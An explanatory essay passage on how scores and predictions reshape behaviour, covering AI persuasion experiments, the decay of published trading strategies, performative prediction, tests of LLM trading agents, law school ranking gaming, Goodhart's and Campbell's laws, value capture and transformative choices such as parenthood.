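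These results show that language models need not fail when graded on people's responses. They bear less on Maloo's claim that models are exploitable, because the listeners had nothing to gain from misleading the AI, and the coached debaters competed alongside it for listeners' agreement instead of bargaining with it. The AI's advantage also seems to have come from the volume of information it provided, which does not require a detailed model of the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people might do better in speech, or with listeners who already know and trust them.

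The AI's advantage extended to real money, at least for small amounts. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The changes of opinion had also mostly faded by a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

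## Financial trading: strategies that lose value when others learn them

A trader's score is profit, which is easy to count, and programs submit most of the orders on large stock exchanges. Yet a strategy that has beaten the market for years can stop working even though nobody has changed it. Poker opponents also adapt, but the cards and rules stay the same. In a market, other people's trades set the prices that a strategy tries to predict, so the prices change when rivals learn it. Ankit Maloo describes how a quantitative trading firm can lose its advantage this way. The firm acts on a signal, competitors detect it, and the advantage shrinks. Others then start trading just ahead of the firm and faking the signal to take even more of its money.

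An index fund can follow the same fixed strategy for decades, holding shares of every company in a market in proportion to each company's total market value. But it earns only the market's average return, less a small fee. The strategies that lose value as others learn them are those meant to beat that average.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In his *General Theory* of 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, while they do the same. Anyone who plans to sell a share next month is in a similar position, because its price will depend on what buyers at that time expect later buyers to pay. A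 share in a poor company can therefore still be a good purchase.

Economists study this kind of reasoning with a simpler game. Everyone writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best choice is 22, and after that 15, 10 and 7. After n steps of this reasoning the answer is

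50 × (2/3)ⁿ,

which approaches 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Suppose the highest number anyone chooses is above 0. Two thirds of the average must be lower than that number, so whoever chose it would have a better chance with a smaller one.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this version in four groups, with a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round the average was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. The winning target was about 25, close to the answer of someone who reasons two steps and stops, and about a quarter of the players chose a number near there. Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In one group the average fell from 37.7 to 20.2, 10.0 and then 3.2, while in another it was still 16.7 in the last round. Zero was not the best choice in any round. Most players did not learn to reason further ahead. They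 usually went about two steps below the previous average, and their numbers fell because that average kept falling.

In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy protects a player whatever the opponent does. When success depends on judging how far other people will reason, that strategy loses to anyone who judges it better. A trader can make the same mistake by betting against an overpriced share too early, and then run out of money while others are still buying.

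Nagel points out that Keynes's own contest corresponds to guessing the average instead of two thirds of the average. In that version, any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so reasoning about what others will choose does not favour one number over another. Share prices are less arbitrary because companies earn profits and pay dividends, but a trader with a short horizon may care less about those than about what the next buyer thinks.

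### Patterns that depend on nobody using them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a relationship found in past data can break down once a government relies on it. Past data seemed to show that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could buy jobs with inflation. Lucas argued that such relationships depend on what people expect. An employer who sees the price of her product rise may think that demand for it has grown, and hire more workers. If all prices rise every year, she learns that nothing has changed for her firm, and she stops hiring. A simple version is

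unemployment = normal rate − a × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose the normal unemployment rate is 5%, people expect 2% inflation, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If inflation rises to 6% for a year without warning, unemployment falls to 3%. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the higher inflation remains. The old data were accurate, but they described how people behaved when they did not expect the policy.

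The Lucas critique also applies to trading patterns. If a share reliably rises from $100 on Friday to $103 on Monday, traders who notice will buy on Friday. Their buying pushes Friday's price towards $103, and the gain disappears.

It might seem that competition would eventually remove every such gain, leaving prices that reflect everything anyone knows. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 why this cannot happen when information costs money. If prices already contained the results of all research, each fund could save the cost of research and simply read the prices. But if every fund did this, there would be no research for the prices to reflect, and a fund that did some would make a great deal of money. The market settles in between, with prices wrong by just enough to pay for the research that keeps them from being more wrong. (In their model some people also trade for reasons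 unrelated to a share's value, which stops the price from revealing everything the informed traders know.)

As a simplified example, suppose mispriced shares offer informed funds $1 million a year to split equally, and research costs each fund $100,000. Ten funds can then cover their costs. If an eleventh joins, each receives about $91,000, which is less than it spends on research. If one of the ten leaves, the others receive about $111,000 each, and the profit attracts a replacement. Informed traders can therefore keep making money before costs, but only from information that is expensive to obtain. A formula published in a journal costs almost nothing to learn, so the profits from using it should shrink after publication.

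### What happened to 97 published predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this with 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is any characteristic that seemed to forecast which shares would do better than others, such as a firm's size, its recent returns or the ratio of its accounting value to its market price. For most predictors, they ranked shares by the characteristic each month, bought the fifth that the original study expected to do best, and sold short the fifth that it expected to do worst (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). They measured the predictor's return as the difference between the two groups' returns.

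They compared each predictor's returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of its data and publication, and the years after publication, up to 2013. On average these lasted 323, 56 and 156 months. Their basic regression was

Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + β₁Sᵢₜ + β₂Pᵢₜ + eᵢₜ,

where Rᵢₜ is the return of predictor i in month t and αᵢ is that predictor's own average in the original period. S equals 1 in the gap before publication and 0 otherwise, P equals 1 after publication and 0 otherwise, and e is the part left unexplained.

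McLean and Pontiff use the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication to separate statistical bias from informed trading. Researchers try many formulas and tend to publish the ones that worked, so some published patterns are accidents. An accidental pattern should disappear as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the study, while a real pricing mistake should last until traders learn about it. If the return instead compensates investors for some risk, publication gives them no reason to change their behaviour, and the return should continue.

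The average return in the original data was 0.582% a month. Compared with that average, returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. Bias can explain at most the 26% decline, because some traders probably read early drafts or found the pattern themselves before publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points of the 58% decline for trading by people who learned from the publication.

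Trading also became cheaper over these decades and hedge funds multiplied, which might have weakened every predictor at once. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared each predictor with the average of all the predictors in the same month, and still found a 53% decline after publication. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and short selling rose in shares predicted to do badly relative to those predicted to do well. Predictors relying on shares that were risky or expensive to trade kept more of their returns, as one would expect if informed traders were causing the decline.

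The exact split is less certain. In a May 2013 draft covering 82 characteristics, McLean and Pontiff estimated declines of only about 10% and 35%. CFM's *Academic Papers*, a fund manager's page about its own research, describes an attempt to predict how much each published strategy would weaken. The year of publication alone accounted for 30% of the variation, which fits both explanations, but the other important variables pointed to overfitting, where a formula is tuned so closely to old data that it picks up chance patterns. A predictor can also earn more after publication, as an earlier study found for the strategy of buying recent winners, published in 1993. On average, though, the predictors lost more than half their return but not all of it, roughly what Grossman and Stiglitz's work suggests when trading on a pattern has costs.

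### A model that changes its own data

Statistical learning usually assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens without that assumption. In its first example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also mentions predictions of share prices, which lead to trades that change the prices.

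Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on its predictions. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a data point z. The average loss of a model on the data it brings about is its *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, once in the error and once in the source of the data. The usual response to changing data is to retrain, which ignores the second role. Each new model is simply the best one for the data that the last model produced:

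θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that its own use creates returns the same model. Such a model is the best possible predictor for that data.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which makes its lowest point well defined. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if

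ε < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If ε is larger than that limit or equal to it, retraining can fail to converge.

A trading example shows both outcomes. Suppose that after a certain signal a share would rise by 4% if nobody acted on it. When a model forecasts a rise of θ%, its users buy early and remove k × θ percentage points of that rise, so the rise still to come is 4 − kθ. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and ε is k, so the condition is k < 1. Start with a forecast of 0 and retrain:

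- With k = 0.5, the forecasts go 0, 4, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75 and settle at about 2.67.
- With k = 1, they go 0, 4, 0, 4 and never settle.
- With k = 1.5, they go 0, 4, −2, 7, −6.5 and swing further each time.

A stable forecast exists in all three cases, at 4/(1+k), but retraining overshoots it when the market reacts too strongly. Moving only halfway towards each new answer would fix the second case immediately, since halfway from 0 to 4 is the stable forecast of 2. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey, covers similar methods that slow retraining. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result. Any learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero, like the one poker programs use, will converge to stability.

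A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the forecast itself raises the event's true probability to 0.7 + 0.25θ. Retraining settles where the two agree, at about 77%, with an average squared error of 0.179. A model that forecasts 90% makes the event happen 80% of the time. Its forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is only 0.170 because it makes the outcome more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in other cases retraining can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

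An accurate forecast may also be useless to a trader. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to build predictors that influence outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from them, and discusses whether such predictors are valuable. If traders had removed every exploitable pattern, a forecast that no share would beat any other could be perfectly accurate without helping anyone make money.

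The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when people use it. This assumption fits poorly in a market where rivals are also learning. In the example, k grows as more traders discover the signal. The rise still available at the stable forecast is 2.67% when k is 0.5 but only 0.4% when k is 9, so a firm that retrains perfectly can still find less and less to trade on.

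### Language models as traders

Language models can read news as well as prices, and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that thousands of trading agents already trade with their users' money. Testing them on old data is difficult because a model may have learned what happened from its training data. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual shares had moved in 2022, it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69, and it fell to 0.25 for dates after the training data ended.

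Live tests avoid this problem. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models simulated portfolios and current prices and news for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. All 21 made money on US shares, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%. But share prices generally rose over those weeks, and the published results include no index fund for comparison. On Polymarket, where people bet on events such as a recession, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the worst lost 58%. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. Across the models, success in the two markets was almost uncorrelated.

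To check whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues repeated the calculation with decisions that were several days old, which should do worse if timing mattered. The old decisions did about 2% worse on Polymarket, but a two-day delay very slightly improved the returns on shares. The result for shares is weak evidence that the models can pick the right day to buy one.

Wang instead replayed three periods of the US market, with 56 large companies available to trade, and showed each headline only after the minute it was published. The exact time matters because many headlines came out after the market closed. A simple rule that bought after good earnings news and sold short after bad news seemed to earn 0.32% a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% a trade when he matched them by time. Six models from four companies made 91 runs, each starting with $100,000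 and deciding once every five trading days. The table gives average returns for the runs in which Wang hid company names and dates.

| Period | Lowest and highest model average | S&P 500 fund | Trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January to 11 November 2026 | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| 2022, falling market | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% | 67.4% |

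The models lost less than the fund in 2022 mainly because they held more cash. An investor who keeps half their money in cash loses about half as much when the market falls, without picking better shares. To remove such effects, Wang estimated how much of each run's return came from its exposure to the whole market and to broad groups such as small or fast-growing companies. The remainder, which investors call alpha, might reflect skill. None of the 91 runs had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year. When Wang replaced each share the models traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day, the random choices did about as well.

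The five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy companies with favourable headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to the following week's returns. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines, and did not do clearly worse when he swapped them between companies. In the 2020 crash, the agents cut their shareholdings from 69% of their money at the peak to 14% at the bottom, and had raised them only to 42% by the end of June.

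Wang used small and mid-sized models, so his results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. Three of the six also had training data that ran into 2026, although that should have helped them. The trend-following rule's result needs as much caution as the models' results, because it was the best of five rules in 2026 and the other four did worse than the fund. The list of companies also favoured anyone buying shares in 2020, because Wang chose firms that are large today. Holding all 56 in equal amounts returned 40.1% that year.

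A few weeks of profit are poor evidence because luck is so large compared with any plausible advantage. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. For a run of about a year, the standard error of alpha was typically 7.2 points, so a model would have needed to beat its benchmark by about 14 points to rule out luck with the usual confidence. The error shrinks with the square root of time. Over 50 trading days, a fifth of a year, it would be about 16 points on an annual basis. A model with a real advantage of 5 points a year would need about

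(2 × 7.2 / 5)² ≈ 8 years

to demonstrate it, and the best of 21 models will look skilled after any short contest. Eight years is also a long time for an advantage to last. By the third year after publication, McLean and Pontiff's predictors had on average already lost more than half their return, so a strategy could stop working before its record was long enough to show that it had worked.

### Automation without a permanent formula

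These results count against the models' skill at choosing shares, but they do not show that trading resists automation. Wang found that the agents carried out instructions reliably. When he told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its average shareholding fell by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six comparisons. Programs that place orders, track an index or trade on a signal someone else has found do not need to discover anything new about the market.

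A machine can indefinitely follow a fixed procedure of searching for new patterns every night, trading on them and dropping each one when it fades. It can even estimate in advance how fast a pattern will weaken, as CFM's research tries to do. But the procedure makes money only while it finds patterns that competitors have missed. If every firm ran the same search on the same data, they would all try to buy the same shares on the same morning, and the price would rise before most of them could trade.

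## Law school rankings: a score that changes what people aim for

A published score can change what people want. The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks nearly 200 American law schools every year. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, recounts that before the ranking existed, applicants read about each school's mission, talked to people and visited. One school might specialise in corporate law, another in legal research and another in serving a poor neighbourhood, so applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Now they can skip that step and attend the highest-ranked school that admits them. A columnist admits in Bloomberg's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* that he chose his law school this way.

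### One number from ten measures

U.S. News scores each school on ten measures, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. This is a formal objective, and anyone with the data can come close to reproducing it. In December 2025 the law professor Derek Muller predicted from public data that Stanford would overtake Yale, and in April 2026 it did.

No calculation can settle how much each measure should count. U.S. News changed the weights drastically in 2023 after a revolt by the schools. The old weights are in *Plans for Publication of the 2023-2024 Best Law Schools*, a letter to deans from U.S. News executives Morse and Salmon, and in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2022), a statement by Yale's dean, Heather Gerken. The current weights are in Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) and on TaxProf Blog (2025).

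| Measure | Published in 2022 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Entering students' test scores and grades | 20% | 9% |
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Spending per student | 10% | none |
| Student debt | 5% | none |
| Passing the bar exam | 3% | 25% |
| Everything else | 4% | 8% |

Suppose two schools, Northern and Southern, differ in only two ways. Northern scores 20 points higher (out of 100) on the surveys and on its students' test scores and grades, and Southern scores 20 points higher on jobs and the bar exam. Under the old weights, Northern leads by 20 × (0.60 − 0.21) = 7.8 points. Under the new weights, Southern leads by 20 × (0.58 − 0.34) = 4.8 points, although neither school has changed.

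### How schools chased the number

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder drew on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators for their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Their earlier article, *Rating the Rankings* (2009), describes schools' reactions to the annual results, "ranging from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings" and fears of dismissal. Most educators criticised the rankings' method and resented their influence, but could not ignore them because a change in rank affected applications, alumni and employers.

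Espeland and Sauder attribute this influence to two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a school falls a few places because of a meaningless fluctuation, some applicants with high test scores go elsewhere, its median score drops, and its next rank may fall too. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 show that rank affected both applicants' and schools' decisions, and that for some schools the ranking helped create the differences it reported. Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. A clinic for tenants facing eviction and a strong tax faculty are different kinds of thing, but a ranking reduces the difference between the schools that have them to a number of places.

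Because the formula used median test scores, a school aiming for a median of 165 on the law school admission test gained as much from an applicant with 166 as from one with 175, and lost as much from an applicant with 164 as from one with 150. Schools responded by using scholarships to attract applicants above their target median. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose scores U.S. News did not count until 2009, or admitted them a year later as transfers. Gerken says millions of dollars of scholarship money now go to students with the highest scores instead of the greatest need, and that only Harvard and Yale still give aid entirely according to need.

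Schools also spent money on glossy brochures for the academics who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff told Espeland and Sauder that they had less time to advise students because they had to track down graduates to find out who had jobs. Other schools changed only what they reported. In 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the University of Illinois had counted online legal databases at their estimated market value of $8.78 million, more than 80 times what it paid. The same law school later admitted to reporting false admissions data for years, for which the American Bar Association fined it $250,000 in 2012.

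Attempts to fix the employment measure show how hard it is to tell gaming from good work. Schools could raise their employment rate by paying their own graduates' salaries. After U.S. News stopped giving these school-funded jobs full credit, the number that were full-time, long-term and required a law licence fell by 52%, according to Above the Law's *Law Schools and the Cynicism of Disappearing Jobs* (2016). A better job market might explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that many of the jobs existed to improve rankings. The discount also applied to competitive fellowships that Yale funded so that graduates could work in the public interest. The employment data did not distinguish these fellowships from make-work jobs. Sauder calls the process "a continual game" in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the book.

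### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Two well-known laws from other fields describe what happened. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated one of them in 1975. Britain had dropped its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Officials expected to control the growth of money through interest rates instead, because past data showed a stable relationship between the two, but that relationship soon broke down. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, about measures that become targets, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

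The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, police improved crime statistics by recording offences as less serious ones. In another, a school programme in Texarkana paid a contractor according to pupils' test scores, and the contractor taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

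Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less informative when people aim for it. A high median test score was better evidence of a school's attractiveness before schools began using scholarships to raise it. Campbell's law holds that the activity itself can also get worse, as it does when schools give money that would have helped a poor student to a richer one with a slightly higher score.

### The boycott and the new formula

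Yale had always ranked first when Gerken announced on 16 November 2022 that it would stop supplying data. She objected that U.S. News treated graduates on Yale's fellowships as practically unemployed. It also ignored loan forgiveness when calculating debt, so a school that would pay off the loans of graduates in low-paid public service could look as if it left them heavily in debt. Harvard withdrew the same day, as Hurtado and Maglione reported in *'Profoundly flawed'* (2022). Two days later, Georgetown's dean, William Treanor, complained in *Georgetown Law Withdraws from US News & World Report Rankings* (2022) that the scoring system reflected priorities different from his school's. More than 60 schools eventually joined them, according to the legal journalist David Lat in *The New U.S. News Rankings*.

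U.S. News ranked them anyway, switching to its own reputation surveys and data that the American Bar Association requires every school to publish. It dropped spending per student, which it could get only from the schools, and gave full credit for school-funded fellowships and graduate study. Bloomberg's *US News Alters Law School Rankings After Yale, Harvard Quit* (2023) reports that the magazine conceded its rankings "may not capture the individual nuances of each school". For the 2026 edition, 157 schools responded to the magazine, according to FindLaw.

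The change to fellowships and graduate study mattered a great deal to Yale but little to most schools. According to figures on Muller's blog, Excess of Democracy, only about 2% of 2022 graduates were in school-funded legal jobs or studying for another degree. The new weights had a larger effect. The weight given to the employment rate ten months after graduation rose from 14% of the total to 33%. Muller points out in TaxProf Blog's *Could Yale Really Drop to 5* (2026) that the formula counts every qualifying job the same, so a permanent post at a small local firm counts as much as one at the most selective firm in New York. He also finds the ranks more volatile, because schools' scores are so close together that a modest change in the data can move a school several places. U.S. News reduces some of this volatility by averaging two graduating classes (TaxProf Blog, 2026).

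Schools now have less reason to pay for high test scores and more reason to worry about whether each student will find a job. Muller suggested in an Excess of Democracy post (2023) that schools might rethink admissions, "with lots of promise and lots of peril". A school might do more to help its students find work, but it might also turn down an applicant whose unusual history could make employers hesitate.

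### Paying for half of a job

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest, even if the employer measures that part perfectly. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week. She spends x hours drilling pupils for an exam, which the school can measure, and y hours on discussion, which it cannot. The value of her work is

√(xy), where x + y = 10.

The value is zero if either kind of work is missing. Splitting the ten hours evenly yields √(5 × 5) = 5. If the teacher doesn't mind how she spends the time, a flat salary gives her no reason to refuse that split. But any bonus for x, however small, makes ten hours of drill her best choice, and the value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0.

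Most teachers care about more than the bonus. This one maximises √(xy) + px, where x is her hours of drill, y is her hours of discussion, √(xy) is the value of her work, and p is the bonus for each hour of drill. With no bonus, she still chooses five hours of each. If p is 0.75, her best choice is eight hours of drill and two of discussion, and the value of her work is √16 = 4. If the school raises p to 4/3, she drills for nine hours and the value falls to 3.

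Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an employer cannot measure an essential task, the best bonus for the measurable one may be zero. A flat salary protects the work that can't be measured. Employers can also split the job, paying one person a bonus for the measurable tasks and another a salary for the rest. This result depends on the tasks competing for the same hours. If the teacher responds to a bonus by working a seventh hour on x while keeping five for y, the value rises to √35, or about 5.9.

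### Gaming a score and coming to care about it

The teacher in the example responds to the bonus without changing her mind about what good teaching is. If the school withdraws the bonus, she goes back to an even split. If she had come to believe that good teaching is just exam preparation, she would keep drilling for ten hours after the bonus ended.

Nguyen calls that second change value capture. It occurs when someone with rich or still-developing values finds a simplified, usually quantified version of them in an institution or technology, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. In his spoken summary, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), "the simplified version takes over." His standard example is a couple who wore step counters on a European holiday and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps.

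People can use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform may need a well-known law school to gain influence, so she looks at the ranking, but she also considers which schools teach the work she wants to do and remains free to ignore the ranking. Nguyen also describes a less obvious kind of capture, in which people describe their values as before but use the metric whenever they have to apply them. A scholar may sincerely say she cares about truth and still judge each of her papers by its citations.

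Nguyen accepts that law school administrators may only have been responding to perverse incentives. A dean can think the ranking absurd and still try to rise in it to keep donations coming in. But Nguyen believes that students' values changed. He relies on Espeland and Sauder, who studied students' online discussions and found that a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake. This evidence is suggestive, but employers use the rankings too, so an applicant who only wants a good job might talk about rank in much the same way. Nguyen's example of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, avoids part of this problem. Governments competed to rise in it for no concrete reward, though they may have wanted the prestige, and they largely ignored the long report explaining how crude it was.

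Nguyen argues that people lose something even when they adopt these values willingly, because values work better when people adjust them to their own experience, which a metric does not allow. When he took up rock climbing, he pursued the standard difficulty grades and was miserable. The sport made him happy once he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as he could. People cannot make that kind of adjustment to how a watch counts steps or how U.S. News counts jobs.

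Institutions have good reasons for this rigidity. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter, who contrasts two English measures of land. A hide was the amount needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. This was the information people needed, but only locals could determine it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up. Similarly, any ranking formula that works for 200 schools must leave out what only people who know a particular school can judge, so a better formula would not remove Nguyen's worry.

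Nguyen's argument is more convincing for aims that vary between people, such as what someone wants from a career, than for aims that everyone needs to pursue together. He thinks shared targets for vaccination or carbon emissions are worth having despite what they leave out, and proposes "value federalism", in which people set some values together on a large scale and others locally or alone.

### Why scores are a pleasure in games

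Scores cause little trouble in games and are a large part of why people enjoy them. Ordinary aims are vague and conflict with one another, so parents and lawyers can rarely be sure they have done well, whereas a basketball player knows exactly what she is trying to do and whether it worked. Nguyen calls games "an existential balm" because they offer a rest from that uncertainty. In his earlier work on games, he argues that players often adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Friends playing charades, for example, try hard to win but don't feel they have wasted the evening if they lose.

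*The Score* (2026), his book on scoring systems, contrasts this pleasure with what metrics do in corporations and bureaucracies. A game's goal is temporary. Players can stop, switch to another game or agree to change the rules, and afterwards they can ask whether they had a good time, which the score does not measure. The score's narrowness does no harm because the rest of life goes on outside the game. Law schools and their applicants cannot leave the rankings so easily. U.S. News kept ranking Yale after it refused to send its data, and an applicant who ignores the list will still meet employers who consult it. People who cannot put a score aside have less chance to notice that it has replaced what they wanted.

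Metrics also make people's choices easier to explain. It is easier to say that a school is ranked ninth than to explain why a small school with a housing clinic felt right. Nguyen argues that once everyone accepts the same list, they no longer have to justify their choices to one another. But before the list, an applicant who wanted to defend tenants and one who wanted to arrange mergers would have named different schools as the best. If both now name Stanford, they agree because they read the same ranking, not because they want the same things from a law school. If the magazine changed the weights, they might both name another school.

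### What outsiders gain from a score

Without a ranking, applicants with lawyers in the family can find out which schools lead to good jobs, while others have only the brochures. An article in Above the Law (2025) mocks the rankings but credits them with having "democratized insider knowledge". They gave outsiders a rough idea of which groups of schools were better, even if the exact order meant little. Public definitions also make it harder to mislead people. The article in which Sauder described the continual game notes that, after U.S. News and the American Bar Association toughened their rules, a school could no longer count a job in a beauty salon the same way as one at a law firm.

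Scores can also protect people from favouritism. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme. In 2005 the district began screening every child with a test. The minimum standard did not change, but the share of disadvantaged children who qualified rose by 180%, because adults had not nominated many able children. Nguyen is right that standard measures miss local knowledge, but people who judge by local knowledge also bring local prejudices to their decisions.

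Publishing scores can even improve what they measure. *Report Cards* (2017), by Tahir Andrabi, Jishnu Das and Asim Khwaja, reports an experiment in 112 Pakistani villages, each with several public and private schools. In half the villages, chosen at random, families received their child's test results and the average for every school in the village. A year later, test scores there were 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the other villages, private school fees were 17% lower and primary enrolment was 4.5% higher. Weak private schools improved, and better ones tended to cut their fees.

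Parents there could act on the information because they had several schools within reach and had previously found it hard to tell which taught well. The researchers ran the tests themselves, which left schools little room to manipulate the results, and schools had little time to learn how. American law schools studied their formula for decades, and the experiment cannot show whether the villages' gains would survive a similar period.

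Performance pay has also worked in conditions where the multitask model might have predicted trouble. In Andhra Pradesh, India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman offered teachers in 200 randomly chosen rural government schools bonuses for improving maths and language scores, and compared these schools with 100 that had no bonuses. They reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) that after two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. A gain of 0.27 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. These pupils also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

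The results of a programme in Kenya were much closer to what Campbell would have expected. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found in *Teacher Incentives* (2010) that prizes for teachers raised scores on the exams that determined the prizes, but the gains did not last after the prizes ended. The teachers held extra sessions to prepare for the exam, but they came to work no more often and set no more homework. The Indian teachers reported setting more homework as well as giving extra classes, so they seem to have added work instead of taking time from other subjects. The Indian tests also included unfamiliar questions that required understanding, which made drilling less useful. Comparing two programmes in different countries does not establish which of these differences mattered most.

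As another safeguard, the Indian bonuses depended on how much pupils improved, so a school gained nothing from having pupils who already did well. The law school rankings lack this safeguard. U.S. News rewards the share of graduates who pass the bar exam, and a law school can raise that share by admitting students who would have passed wherever they studied.

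## Becoming a parent: choices that change what the chooser wants

Having a child often changes what a person cares about. Someone who used to put evenings with friends first may come to prefer evenings at home with the baby. Unlike value capture, this change doesn't involve a score or metric, and people deciding whether to have a child can often foresee it. That makes it hard to apply expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, to the decision. Under the theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. But the theory doesn't specify whether to use the values she has now or those she will have afterwards.

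### What a prospective parent cannot know

In modern culture, couples are told to think carefully about what having a child would be like for them, compare it with life without one, and then choose. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that no choice made this way is rational, whether or not they decide to have a child.

Paul's argument starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she cannot tell whether it will delight or terrify her, so she has no basis for putting a value on it. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if people can find out what it is like only by having it, as with tasting Vegemite.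 An experience is *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Having a first child is usually both, so a prospective parent cannot assign some of the values that expected utility theory needs.

| Option | Value by her present preferences | Value by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | Missing, because she does not know what it would be like | Missing, and the child may change the preferences themselves |
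| Remain childless | Roughly known from her life so far | Probably similar, though people also change with age |

Knowing the second row is not enough, because she has to compare it with the first. Switching to a rule that works without probabilities doesn't help either. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she still needs to know how bad each outcome is. The rule also leads to strange advice. Crooked Timber's *What you can’t expect when you’re expecting* (2013) gives the example of Suzy, who believes she would love to have a baby. If having a child and bitterly regretting it is the worst outcome, the rule implies that Suzy and everyone else should stay childless.

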